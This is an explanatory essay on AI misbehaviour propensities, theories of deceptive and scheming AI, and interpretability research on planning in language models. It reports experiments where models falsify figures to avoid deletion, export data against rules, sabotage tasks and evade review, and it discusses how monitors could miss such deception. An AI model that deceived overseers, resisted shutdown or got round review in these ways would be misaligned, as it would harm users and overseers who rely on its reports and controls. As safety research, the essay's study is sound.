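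A sharper test is to make the misbehaviour pointless and see whether it stops. Järviniemi and colleagues varied whether the forbidden act would achieve its apparent purpose. This made little difference to the models' behaviour on average, which they take as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences. They add that the models may not have noticed whether the act would work, because the scenarios often signalled this more subtly than they signalled threats or conflicts.

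### A rate for each situation

A model's disposition to misbehave can be written as a function that gives a probability for each situation:

$$p_M(s) = P(\text{misbehaviour} \mid \text{model } M,\ \text{situation } s)$$

Testers often report a single average. If $q(s)$ is the share of tests that use situation $s$, the average is

$$\bar{p}_M = \sum_s q(s)\, p_M(s)$$

This average can leave out most of what matters about the disposition. Suppose testers give two models a thousand export tasks, each with a rule against exporting without the owner's approval.

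| Situation | Share of tests | Model A exports | Model B exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 80% | 1% | 1% |
| Urgent deadline | 10% | 41% | 1% |
| Data owner can't be reached | 10% | 1% | 41% |
| Average | | 5% | 5% |

Both models average 5%, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% + 0.1 × 1% = 5%. Suppose a company uses them in an office where half the tasks are urgent and the data's owner always answers. Model A would export data against the rule in 21% of tasks and model B in 1%. Monitoring urgent tasks more closely would help with model A but not with model B.

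*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticises single scores because they depend on the mix of situations in the test. Manley and Wasserman's account of fragility has a similar problem, since someone has to decide how much each possible case counts.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues try to measure a tendency in a way that doesn't depend on the mix. They use "propensity" for a systematic tendency in a model's behaviour, as opposed to a capability, which is what the model is able to do. More capability generally helps, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. Suppose a model has to choose the pot with more money, and the red pot holds $100. If the blue pot holds $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a much stronger preference for red and still choose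 correctly. Each question therefore has a range of propensity levels, from $b_l$ to $b_u$, at which a model is likely to succeed:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's level of the propensity, and $\sigma$ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The number $a$ sets how sharply success falls off at the edges of the range, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. The researchers estimate $\theta$ by finding the value that makes a model's answers to many questions most probable. Values estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on others, and combining propensities with capabilities improved the predictions.

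They tried this on four propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer without knowing. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the materials to 28 propensities, including need for power and Machiavellianism. They have checked the questions but not yet used them to measure any model. For the check, a second language model judged the range of levels at which the intended answer to each question was right. Both ends of its range were within one level of the intended range for 83% of the questions, and both matched exactly for 31%.

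### How much the situation matters

A single value of $\theta$ is most useful if a tendency stays fairly steady across situations. Experiments on scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues a goal its users would object to, suggest that tendencies often aren't that steady.

In one 2026 experiment, researchers had Gemini 3 Pro analyse a budget in which the cheapest option was to delete the agent itself. The model falsified the figures in 3 of 100 runs. The rate rose to 59% when the researchers added a passage to its instructions, taken from a real product, the Comet web browser, that encouraged the agent to act independently. It fell to 7% when they removed only the file-editing tool, but went back up to 63% when they removed all the tools.

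Some changes had the effect one would expect if the agent were trying to survive. The rate of falsification was 3% without the threat of deletion, and 7% when the agent's analysis was only one of many inputs to the decision. But in some versions, telling the agent that the user would read the spreadsheet later made it falsify the figures more often. From its written reasoning, this seemed to draw its attention to the chance to edit the spreadsheet first.

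The UK AI Security Institute looked for more general patterns. Järviniemi and colleagues, who work there, collected 628,653 runs from 23 models in 11 simulated settings, changing twelve factors independently. They modelled the probability of misbehaviour as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(b + c_1 + \dots + c_{12})\big)}$$

where $b$ is a baseline for the model and setting, and each $c_i$ is the contribution of one factor. In this formula, each factor multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by a fixed amount. If the rate is 5%, the odds are 1 to 19. A factor that multiplies the odds by 1.5 makes them 1.5 to 19, which is a rate of about 7%.

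In UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, giving the AI a goal or creating a conflict between its goals and people's increased misbehaviour in 92% of the combinations of model and setting where either factor had a clear effect. Six of the study's twelve factors, such as threats and oversight, were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing its own goals. The other six included the date and the wording of instructions. Each group explained about half of the change in behaviour, though the split depends on which factors the researchers chose. It is also unclear why goal conflict matters. UK AISI points out that a model might be pursuing its own goals, or the conflict might just make the forbidden option more noticeable.

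The drop from 59% to 7% is much larger, dividing the odds by about 19. One reason for the gap is that the institute's figures are averages, in which strong effects in opposite directions cancel out. Another is that the researchers started with a combination of model and prompt selected for its high rate. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that almost any change to such a setup is likely to lower the rate. Selection can't be the whole explanation, however, because removing all the tools didn't lower it. The formula also assumes that a factor has the same effect on the odds whatever the other factors are, which may not be true of tools.

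Selection affects absolute rates even more. The institute's first scenarios usually produced no misbehaviour, and the researchers revised them until some appeared. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) report scheming in 22% to 32% of runs even when the agent had no long-term goal and was under no pressure, but they had kept only scenarios in which at least one model schemed during development. Their comparisons between conditions are more informative than the absolute rates. Pressure alone, such as a threat to replace the agent if it failed, added 2 to 8.5 percentage points. An explicit long-term goal in the prompt raised the rate to 74% to 81%.

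### Whether the tendency belongs to the model

Models differ greatly in the same situation, which suggests that the tendency belongs at least partly to the model, even though one tool can make this much difference. In the simulated laboratory of Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other eleven models never did so in a combined 200 runs. The researchers developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have exaggerated the difference.

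Philosophers have a similar dispute about ordinary objects. Lewis holds that dispositions are intrinsic, so exact duplicates under the same laws of nature must have the same ones. He imagines a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, ready to cast a protective spell the instant it is struck. The glass wouldn't break, but it is just as fragile as an unprotected duplicate. By this reasoning, two copies of a model have the same dispositions even if only one has a strict prompt.

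Some dispositions seem to depend on a thing's surroundings as well as on the thing itself. Sydney Shoemaker's front-door key is disposed to open his front door, but it would lose that disposition if he changed the lock, although the key itself would not have changed. One reply is that the key was only ever disposed to open locks of a certain type, and it still is. Jennifer McKitrick thinks this reply fails, and lists weight and vulnerability as further examples.

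For a language model, much of this dispute depends on which quantity is meant. The whole function $p_M$ belongs to the model, because fixing the weights and sampling settings fixes the probability of misbehaviour in every possible situation, including untried ones. A particular rate, such as 59%, belongs to the model together with its prompt and tools. Lewis himself allows that a system of two parts can have a disposition, as when a person and a coloured disc are disposed to produce a sensation of yellow when they come together. This view is consistent with the work of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, who used prompts to move the same models to different levels of a propensity.

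Developers can change the weights, so they need to know as much as possible about the whole function. A company that uses the model needs the rate for its own combination of model, prompt and tools, and has to measure it again whenever any of these changes. In the budget experiment, a company that tested the agent without the file-editing tool would have measured a rate of 7%. If it then added the tool so that the agent could correct typing errors, the agent would have falsified the figures in more than half of its runs.

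## Whether harm needs a plan to harm

Researchers disagree about what happens inside a system before it deceives someone. How often it deceives doesn't show whether it planned to. An agent that falsifies a budget in 59% of its runs might plan the deception every time or never.

### Deception from harmless parts

Nate Soares, in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), argues that a system could deceive people without first having any thought that looks deceptive. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and was answering researchers who hoped to train deception away. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

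1. Deceiving its overseers would in fact help a system to achieve some of its aims.
2. A capable system has general habits of thought for finding useful facts and exploiting them.
3. These habits can combine into a deceptive course of action even though none of them is deceptive alone.
4. So there may be no earlier deceptive thought for a monitor to detect.

Soares illustrates this with a story about an AI that designs experiments for a biology laboratory run by people. Training has given it a mechanism that shuts down any thought about deceiving them. The AI notices that the laboratory is slow to start on long lists of instructions. This is because the staff review them, but the AI can't think about that, so it treats the delay as an ordinary obstacle. When its thoughts keep stalling, a general routine for getting unstuck translates the problem into an abstract network. Some points in the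 network stand for staff members, and numbers show how carefully each person checks instructions. A search through the network finds a solution, which is to send a dozen small requests first and the long list on a particular weekday. The mechanism never fires, because it has never had to work on abstract networks.

Soares calls the story itself unlikely, but uses it to argue that any system able to do such work must have some general techniques, and that some combination of them will get around the mechanism.

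### Whether the premises hold

Deception helps an agent only in some tasks. If the owner of a customer table approves every request within a minute, an agent gains almost nothing by exporting the table secretly. It gains more if the owner is slow or strict. In Soares's view, whether deception helps depends on the agent's surroundings, so training the agent's thoughts doesn't change it. Soares's *Truth and Advantage*, a shorter companion piece, lists three ways to keep a system honest. Developers can ensure that deception wouldn't help, stop the system from noticing that it would, or stop the system from acting on what it notices. Soares thinks the first is as hard as the whole problem of giving an AI the right aims.

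Current models' misbehaviour may not depend much on whether it offers an advantage. The models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested misbehaved about as often when the forbidden act was pointless as when it was useful, though they may not have detected that it was pointless.

Most people would accept that capable agents have general habits for exploiting facts, since those habits are much of what makes them useful. It is less clear whether training can stop agents from applying them to one particular fact. Soares compares this to hiding the shape of the Earth from an AI. A weak system will believe whatever flat-Earth writing it reads, but a stronger one that learns trigonometry, how shadows work and where Alexandria and Syene are can work out from the shadows in the two cities that the Earth is round. Its developers can't count on catching a half-formed belief in a round Earth and training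 it away, because the system may have only the separate skills and facts until it combines them.

The comparison works better for beliefs than for actions. Soares admits that he offers little defence of the claim that stopping a system from exploiting an advantage is as hard as stopping it from noticing a truth. Evidence pushes any competent reasoner towards believing that the Earth is round, but a person can know that cheating would benefit them and still not cheat. Soares replies that such restraint may fail when the same kind of act is described differently. Paul Tibbets had probably learned as a child not to hurt people, yet he flew the plane that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

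Deception has arisen from harmless parts in simulated evolution. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* retells an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His program measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to slow down in the test environment and speed up again once released. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to speed up at random, so that some got through. A search for deceptive thinking would have found nothing, because the organisms didn't think. Ofria solved the problem by having the program track copying rates in the main environment and delete fast-copying organisms there, so that behaving well in a test no longer helped them.

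One objection is that fooling an overseer is hard, so some process has to find a way to do it. In Ofria's experiment, selection found one over many generations. Training could do the same for a language model. If it rewarded reports that people liked, it might produce a model with a disposition to write false reports but no plan to deceive, because the model never considers their effect on the reader. The AI in Soares's story, by contrast, finds its trick within a single task, so some process inside it has to search for that trick.

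Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, asked why a blocked system would turn to an abstract network when it could try something far more mundane. Soares agreed that the question was fair. In a mundane version, the system might learn that short requests go through faster and so split the long list into short ones. This might evade review just as well, and it would leave much less inside the system for a monitor to read.

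### What remains to detect

In the original story, the AI does have a plan once the search ends, and it sends the dozen small requests because of that plan. But the AI never represents the plan as deceptive, so a monitor for thoughts about deceiving people would miss it.

A monitor that could read the plan could stop it at any time before the long list goes out. In the story, that could give it days, because the AI waits for a particular weekday. An agent that acts as soon as it finds a solution might leave only seconds. One commenter on Soares's post suggested feeding the AI's finished output back into it and checking whether it recognises the output as deceptive, regardless of how it was produced. This would fail if the AI had learned to produce output that would fool it on a later reading, which the commenter thought would be hard to rule out.

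The mundane version is harder to catch. Even a perfect reader of hidden states might find only something like "short requests go through faster". Recognising that this will defeat a review requires information about the review, so the monitor has to predict what the plan will do in the world as well as read it. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* raises the related difficulty that researchers still have to work out how descriptions such as "deception" relate to the mechanisms inside a model.

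### Honesty as an aim

Readers also debated in the comments whether a system could come to have honesty as one of its own goals. One commenter thought the AI in the story was bound to go wrong because it applied its intelligence to the biology and not to being honest. If it cared about honesty as much as the biology, it would look for subtle ways its plans might mislead people, and would be glad to find and fix them.

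Another reader compared such an AI to people who run a business and refuse to break certain rules. One of them suggests turning the business problem into an abstract search and hiring contractors to carry out whatever steps the search produces. Another objects that this is just a way around the rules, and wants to check first that the steps don't break them.

It is harder to explain how an AI would acquire this aim. The first commenter described one possible way, using the analogy of a hot stove. Touching it hurts, so the thought of touching it becomes unpleasant, and then so does the thought of *wanting* to touch it. Punishing deception might similarly produce a wish not to want to deceive. A critic replied that deception is much harder to recognise than touching a stove, because it takes so many forms. Training would at first produce only separate aversions, and the AI would have to work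 out what they had in common. It might then conclude that they were obstacles to its other aims and look for ways around them.

The first commenter answered that two competing aims can stay in balance, and gave a mathematical example. Suppose an agent divides one unit of effort between honesty, $a$, and results, $1-a$, and wants to maximise

$$\log a + \log(1-a)$$

The best choice satisfies $1/a = 1/(1-a)$, so $a = 1/2$. Giving up either aim completely would be infinitely bad by the agent's own standard, so it has no reason to remove either. Both aims can last in this example, but such an agent would still trade some honesty for results. The commenter also conceded that punishing deception was a poor method, partly because it could make even checking a plan for deception unpleasant.

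An AI that has honesty as a goal would be easier to monitor in one respect than an AI that only avoids deception by reflex. To check its own plans, it has to represent whether each one would deceive someone, and a probe might be able to detect that representation.

### Systems that would plan early

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* describes systems that would have betrayal in mind long before they acted. Carlsmith calls a system a "schemer" if it performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A schemer has to understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the current training task, and judge that scoring well now will help. Carlsmith put the chance of getting a schemer at about 25% if developers used the ordinary methods of the time to train a model that was goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat more capable than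 people.

A schemer behaves well because it calculates that doing so helps it gain power, and it has to be ready to stop when that changes. This readiness resembles one of Bratman's partial plans, with the date of the betrayal left open. Scheming also takes extra reasoning, such as checking for opportunities to defect. Carlsmith suggests making that reasoning harder, for example by putting models under time pressure or making them rely on written reasoning that people can read.

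A schemer might also be worse at its job. Carlsmith imagines Bob, an animal rights advocate who works on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities, and Fred, who enjoys the work. Bob tries as hard as Fred, but he is gentler with the animals and his distress distracts him. If a schemer's values affect its work in the same way, its performance might reveal that it is scheming.

Even so, a schemer might not think about betrayal in every run. It could behave well out of habit for long periods and reconsider only when something important changed. A monitor reading an ordinary run could then find nothing, even though the system would turn on its users in the right circumstances. A schemer would also try to look harmless in any test of its motives.

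Carlsmith assumes that these systems pursue goals fairly coherently, and says confusion about this is one of the most likely ways the whole debate could be misguided. People often act on impulse. Someone walking past a jar of cookies may reach for one without having decided to. A model's behaviour might likewise come from a mix of impulses and rules of thumb, and a schemer probably needs to be more coherent than that. One participant in *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, a dialogue from late 2023, called the arguments for expecting this kind of deception flimsy.

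Ruan and colleagues found that models often scheme to achieve a long-term goal that someone writes into the prompt, but this doesn't show that training gives models such goals.

### CICERO's betrayals

The board game Diplomacy gives players good reasons to betray their allies. They negotiate in private, then write their moves in secret, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In July 2023, two members of the forum LessWrong argued about CICERO, a system that Meta built to play the game. One said that CICERO never lied about its intentions, because it told an ally what it planned to do at the time and only later changed its plan and attacked. If so, someone who searched its internal states for deception when it made the promise would have found none.

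The other member doubted that the betrayals arose without earlier signs. This member argued that a good planner would consider betraying an ally as early as possible, and that full access to CICERO's calculations would show how close it came to doing so on each turn. The first member replied that CICERO predicted its own future behaviour too optimistically, and that its training favoured this optimism because it made the messages more convincing. The other member asked for evidence, and compared the part of CICERO that wrote messages to a press secretary who is told the current plan but not the alternatives.

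Both could be right, because considering a betrayal is different from deciding on one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CICERO assigns a value of 0.50 to keeping a promise on each of three successive turns, and values of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.52 to breaking it. It betrays its ally on the third turn, having considered it on all three but with no plan to do it on the first two. An alarm that detected CICERO considering betrayal would go off on every turn, including the honest ones. The shrinking gap between the values would still be a useful warning.

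CICERO would have a plan if it were steering the game towards a profitable betrayal several turns ahead, since its earlier moves would serve that betrayal. The second member raised this possibility but thought it less likely, because it would require more complex modelling of the other players.

### Weakness of will

*The Seeds of Scheming* (Yang, 2025) offers a third explanation, that what looks like scheming may be a series of small lapses in which a model acts against its own judgement. Philosophers call this *akrasia*, or weakness of will. For example, a person who believes it would be better to stop drinking may still accept another glass without having a secret plan to drink.

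Yang asked eleven models whether scheming was the best course of action, all things considered. All eleven rejected it, giving both practical and moral reasons. Four of them had featured in a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, which found behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests. Yang treats the contrast as strong evidence of weakness of will, meaning that the models act against their own judgement of what is best. But a schemer would also say that it was against scheming, so the answers can't be used to distinguish weakness of will from scheming.

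Yang also built a benchmark of 132 questions with known answers, such as the capital of France. When a model answered correctly, Yang asked the question again in three other forms: reworded, after about 250 tokens of unrelated text, and with a "temptation" to answer wrongly. The temptation was a remark that many people say the capital is London, a multiple-choice list with a wrong option, or a question such as "It's not Paris, is it?"

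Llama 3.1 8B kept 99% to 100% of its correct answers after rewording or a delay, but only 83% to 88% under temptation. Under temptation, GPT-4o-mini kept 94% to 96% and Qwen2.5 7B kept 96% to 97%. Larger models tended to resist social pressure better, but the trends for the other two temptations were mixed. Yang describes the method as preliminary and far too simple.

The results show that a misleading prompt can change a model's answer. They don't show that the model acted against its judgement, because the prompt may have changed the judgement itself. If someone hears that many people say London and starts to doubt that the answer is Paris, they aren't being weak-willed. A better test would check whether the model still judges an act to be wrong while doing it. Muse-Glimmer's case comes closer to meeting this test, because it stopped the reserved cluster in the same step in which it wrote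 that doing so required permission.

Yang only proposes that small lapses can lead to apparent scheming, and leaves the idea that lapses could build up in groups of agents to future work. Independent lapses would rarely produce a cover-up that takes several steps. For example, if a cover-up takes five steps and the model has an independent 10% chance of a lapse at each, all five would happen in one run out of 100,000, because $0.1^5 = 0.00001$. If a model covers things up often, something must link the steps. The link could be a plan, a pressure that lasts throughout the run, or the text the model has already written, since Yang notes that a model's output can seem to pull its later opinions along with it. In the last case, one lapse could lead to a consistent series of lies that the model never planned.

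Yang doubts that most current models plan in their hidden states, because these models write one token at a time. But a hidden state can represent words the model hasn't written yet, so a model that writes this way could still plan ahead.

### Hours before and seconds before

Suppose an agent starts work at 9 a.m. and exports the forbidden table at 3 p.m. The three accounts differ on what an investigator would find in a complete record of the agent's hidden states and text.

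If Soares is right, the agent spends the morning on ordinary problem-solving. It learns that approvals are slow and looks for ways to avoid delays. Seconds before the export, it has found a method that happens to bypass the owner, such as copying the rows in batches too small to need approval. The investigator finds no thought about deceiving anyone at either time, but could have seen the danger by working out what the method would do.

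One of Carlsmith's schemers would already have its hostile goal before nine o'clock. It does good work during the morning because it judges that this serves the goal, and it may check whether anyone is watching. Seconds before three, it concludes that the table is worth the risk. The investigator could have found the goal hours earlier, if the agent was actively using it and the investigator could recognise it.

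On Yang's account, the agent sincerely judges all morning that it shouldn't export the table without approval. Then a message arrives saying that everyone else in the office just exports it. The judgement may still be readable in the hidden states as the agent begins the command, but it no longer controls what the agent does. The investigator finds no plan to export the table, only a sudden rise in the probability of exporting it after the message.

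Researchers could help tell these cases apart by rerunning the afternoon many times. If the model had a lapse, it should refuse in many of the reruns, unless the pressure was very strong. Yang points out that combining several sampled answers often recovers a model's better judgement. A schemer should export the table in most runs, but not when it believes someone is watching. The agent in Soares's account should keep getting around the approval, often by a different route.

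## How far ahead language models plan inside the network

If an agent forms a plan at 9 a.m. to export a table at 3 p.m., something has to carry that plan through everything the agent does in between. The plans researchers have found in language models' hidden states are for words, such as the rhyme at the end of a line, and most extend only a few tokens ahead.

Looking ahead helps a network play games, because the value of a move depends on what follows it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) summarises two examples. Erik Jenner and colleagues found that the chess network Leela Chess Zero represents the best moves up to three ply ahead, where a ply is one player's turn. Thomas Bush and colleagues found that a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, has states that encode the sequence of box moves that solves the puzzle.

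A language model has less obvious reason to look ahead, because its basic training scores only its prediction of the next token. But in 2023, Koyena Pal and colleagues trained a probe that could predict a model's likely tokens several places ahead from a single hidden state, at least at some layers. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) found little sign of this in small models and a modest amount in larger ones. *Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wu's group also distinguished two explanations. Only the first, "pre-caching", resembles planning, because the model does work now that is useful only for a later token. In the second, "breadcrumbs", the work it does for the next token happens to be useful for later tokens too.

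### What counts as a plan for a word

A probe can predict a future word even when the model has no plan to write it. Suppose a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could easily predict the 12 from the hidden states at 6, but counting in twos takes no planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use this example to argue that a definition of latent planning must be about causes. On their definition, a model plans for a word if it has an internal representation of that word which does two things:

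- It causes the model to write the word at some point after the very next token. They call this forward planning.
- It causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to the planned one. They call this backward planning.

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows why the definition requires both forward planning and an effect on the words leading up to the planned one. A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so "Austin" doesn't affect the words before it.

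Hanna and Ameisen's definition doesn't require the model to have settled on the word, so a model could meet it while still representing two candidates.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether models use the information that a probe finds. They gave models the opening sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced the hidden states at that token, in every layer, with those from another prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tried, the other prompt's animal appeared less than 10% of the time. The models could also have stored the information at other tokens, which the experiment didn't change. But the wording gave no sign of preparation either, since the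 adjectives in "a small, curious fox" would suit many other animals.

### Writing "an" because of "accountant"

The plan in Hanna and Ameisen's clearest example is very short. They gave models the words "Someone who handles financial records is" and checked whether the next word was "a" or "an". The right choice depends on a noun the model hasn't written yet.

They used transcoders to follow the computation. A transcoder is an extra network that re-expresses part of a layer's work as a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. Ideally each feature responds to one concept, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it most. They can then trace which features activate which others, and which raise the probability of a given token.

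In Qwen-3 14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), the steps run as follows:

1. The description activates features that represent "accountant" by the time the model reaches "is".
2. Those features activate others that raise the probability of "an".
3. The model writes "an", and then "accountant".

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. Every model wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, which is easy because "a" is the more common word. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Accuracy on "an" rose with size, and only the largest model got it right more than 80% of the time.

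The researchers then set the features for the planned noun to zero where a model had answered correctly, and the probability of "an" fell. Where a model had failed, they multiplied those features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. This worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters too, so these models seem to have part of the mechanism even though they often fail. Neither change had much effect where the right word was "a", perhaps because a model can write "a" by default. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.

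The features for "accountant" might have raised the probability of "an" directly. To check, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the changes while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, so most of the influence passes through the features for "a" and "an".

In a second task, the model completes "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". The model is less likely to be treating "is 1" as one long word, as it might with "an accountant". Small models produced sentences like "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb. The larger models chose the right verb, and changing the features for "1" affected the choice. The method worked less well in Spanish, where the models had to choose between "el" and "la". The models had few features for the planned noun, and changing those features had little effect.

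In these tasks, the model prepares for a word by choosing the word just before it, which is the shortest possible plan that includes any preparation.

### The rabbit couplet

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic found that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku had a plan for a whole line of verse. Asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

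Features for possible rhymes were active before the model wrote any of the couplet's second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word. They used a type of transcoder to trace back from "rabbit" and found important features active at the newline token between the two lines. The sound of "it" had activated features for that rhyme, and these had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

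They tested this by changing the features at the newline:

- When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end on "habit" instead, with the line "His hunger was a powerful habit".
- When they suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, they could make the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme.
- When they made the same change at other tokens, it had no effect. Only the newline mattered.

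The planned word also influenced the words before it. When the model wrote "like", the "rabbit" features were activating comparison features, which are normally active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features removed the comparison as well as the word "rabbit", as the "powerful habit" line shows. So this case meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, with six words between the newline and "rabbit".

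Lindsey and colleagues then added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time, and often made the rest of the line fit it. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and its second line originally ended in "night". With "green" added, the second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In another poem, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

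The experiment shows that the model can plan a line, but not that it usually does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. They also say that their tools gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they highlight are successes.

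### Smaller models that look up the rhyme late

Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 models on couplets, using 985 first lines on 43 topics. The largest model they traced, with 14 billion parameters, produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

The features showed that Qwen-3 14B used a different method from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed", Qwen-3 14B began its second line with little sign of planning. Partway through, features that respond near the end of a line of poetry became active. These caused the model to retrieve the sound of "stayed" from the end of the first line, and it completed the second line as "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

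Hanna and Ameisen looked for a plan by suppressing the features for the first line's rhyme and boosting those for another. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed more than random sampling would explain.

But the new words didn't make the new rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, then had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often from both lines. If it had been planning backward, it should have produced the new rhyme more often from the altered line.

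The researchers did find some sign of plans for short phrases. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was already active while the model was writing "in the". When they boosted such features in ordinary stories, the model sometimes wrote a phrase that led up to the feature's word, such as "a recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, at most 10% of the outputs made sense, contained the word and led up to it.

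### Why the couplet results differ

Qwen-3 14B may be less capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku, but that can't be the whole explanation. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports both forward and backward planning in all 23 open models tested. These models had 1 to 32 billion parameters and included much smaller Qwen-3 models.

They took the average difference in the model's activations between lines with different rhymes, such as "pain" and "sick", and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. In one example, the first line ended in "brick" and Gemma2 9B wrote that the house had stood for years, "enduring every trick". When steered towards the "pain" rhyme, it wrote "enduring sun and rain". Steering also changed the words before the rhyme, from "every" to "sun and".

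Their test for backward planning was easier to pass than Hanna and Ameisen's. It gave the model a finished second line without its last word and without the first line. If the model completed "And stood for years, enduring every" with a word that rhymed with "brick" more often than chance, the remaining words must have been leading towards that rhyme. All 23 models passed. A line written under steering led towards the new rhyme about as strongly as an ordinary line led towards its own.

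With the first line gone, only the second line's wording can favour one rhyme over another, so even a slight tendency shows up. Hanna and Ameisen's test pushed the model strongly towards the new rhyme, which could have hidden a small effect of the wording. They also say that their method of finding rhyme features missed some. The averages that Maar and colleagues used may have captured more of what the model represents.

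The two groups agree more about when the preparation happens. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found that two attention heads (components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones) accounted for most of the steering effect. These heads used information from the end of the first line throughout the second, but affected word choice mainly near the end. Qwen-3 14B occasionally prepares for phrases like "in the night", also near the end of the line. Both results fit a model that keeps the rhyme available and uses it to choose the last few words.

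Maar and colleagues mostly steered the model's plan towards a sound, whereas Lindsey and colleagues changed the particular word it planned. When Maar and colleagues tried to make a line end in "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, steering changed the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge in larger models.

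Maar and colleagues also tested, outside poetry, whether a planned answer influences the words before it. They told Gemma3 27B that there had been 7 keys and that 4 were lost, and had it complete "Now there". It normally wrote "are 3". Steering it towards the answer 1 made it write "is" in 93% of runs and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the verb alone doesn't explain the wrong number. This was one of the best cases, and steering rarely changed the number on the other prompts.

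### Finding where the rhyme is stored

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the plan for the rhyme was at the newline. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) looked for such a planning site in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers began with a control on ordinary text. Using 1,200 passages from a large collection, they trained probes on the model's hidden states to predict the token it would write one or more places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing the most frequent tokens.

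In couplets, the rhyming word came eight tokens after the newline on average. Probes at the newline predicted it far better than probes on ordinary text predicted a token eight places ahead. The newline probes also outperformed probes at the start of the second line, by a margin that grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 38 in the largest. Taken alone, these results might suggest that large models generally store a plan at the newline.

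Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used the information. They ran a model on a first line that ended in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear". They copied a hidden state from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked which word the model rhymed with. When the swap worked, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear".

Swapping the hidden state at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in almost every model above the smallest sizes. Swapping it at the newline produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of runs in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in the other 13 models, including Llama-3.1-70B, regardless of how accurately a probe could read the rhyme there. In Gemma-3-27B, the swap had an effect at the last word in the early layers, and at the newline from around layer 30. Five attention heads accounted for most of the effect.

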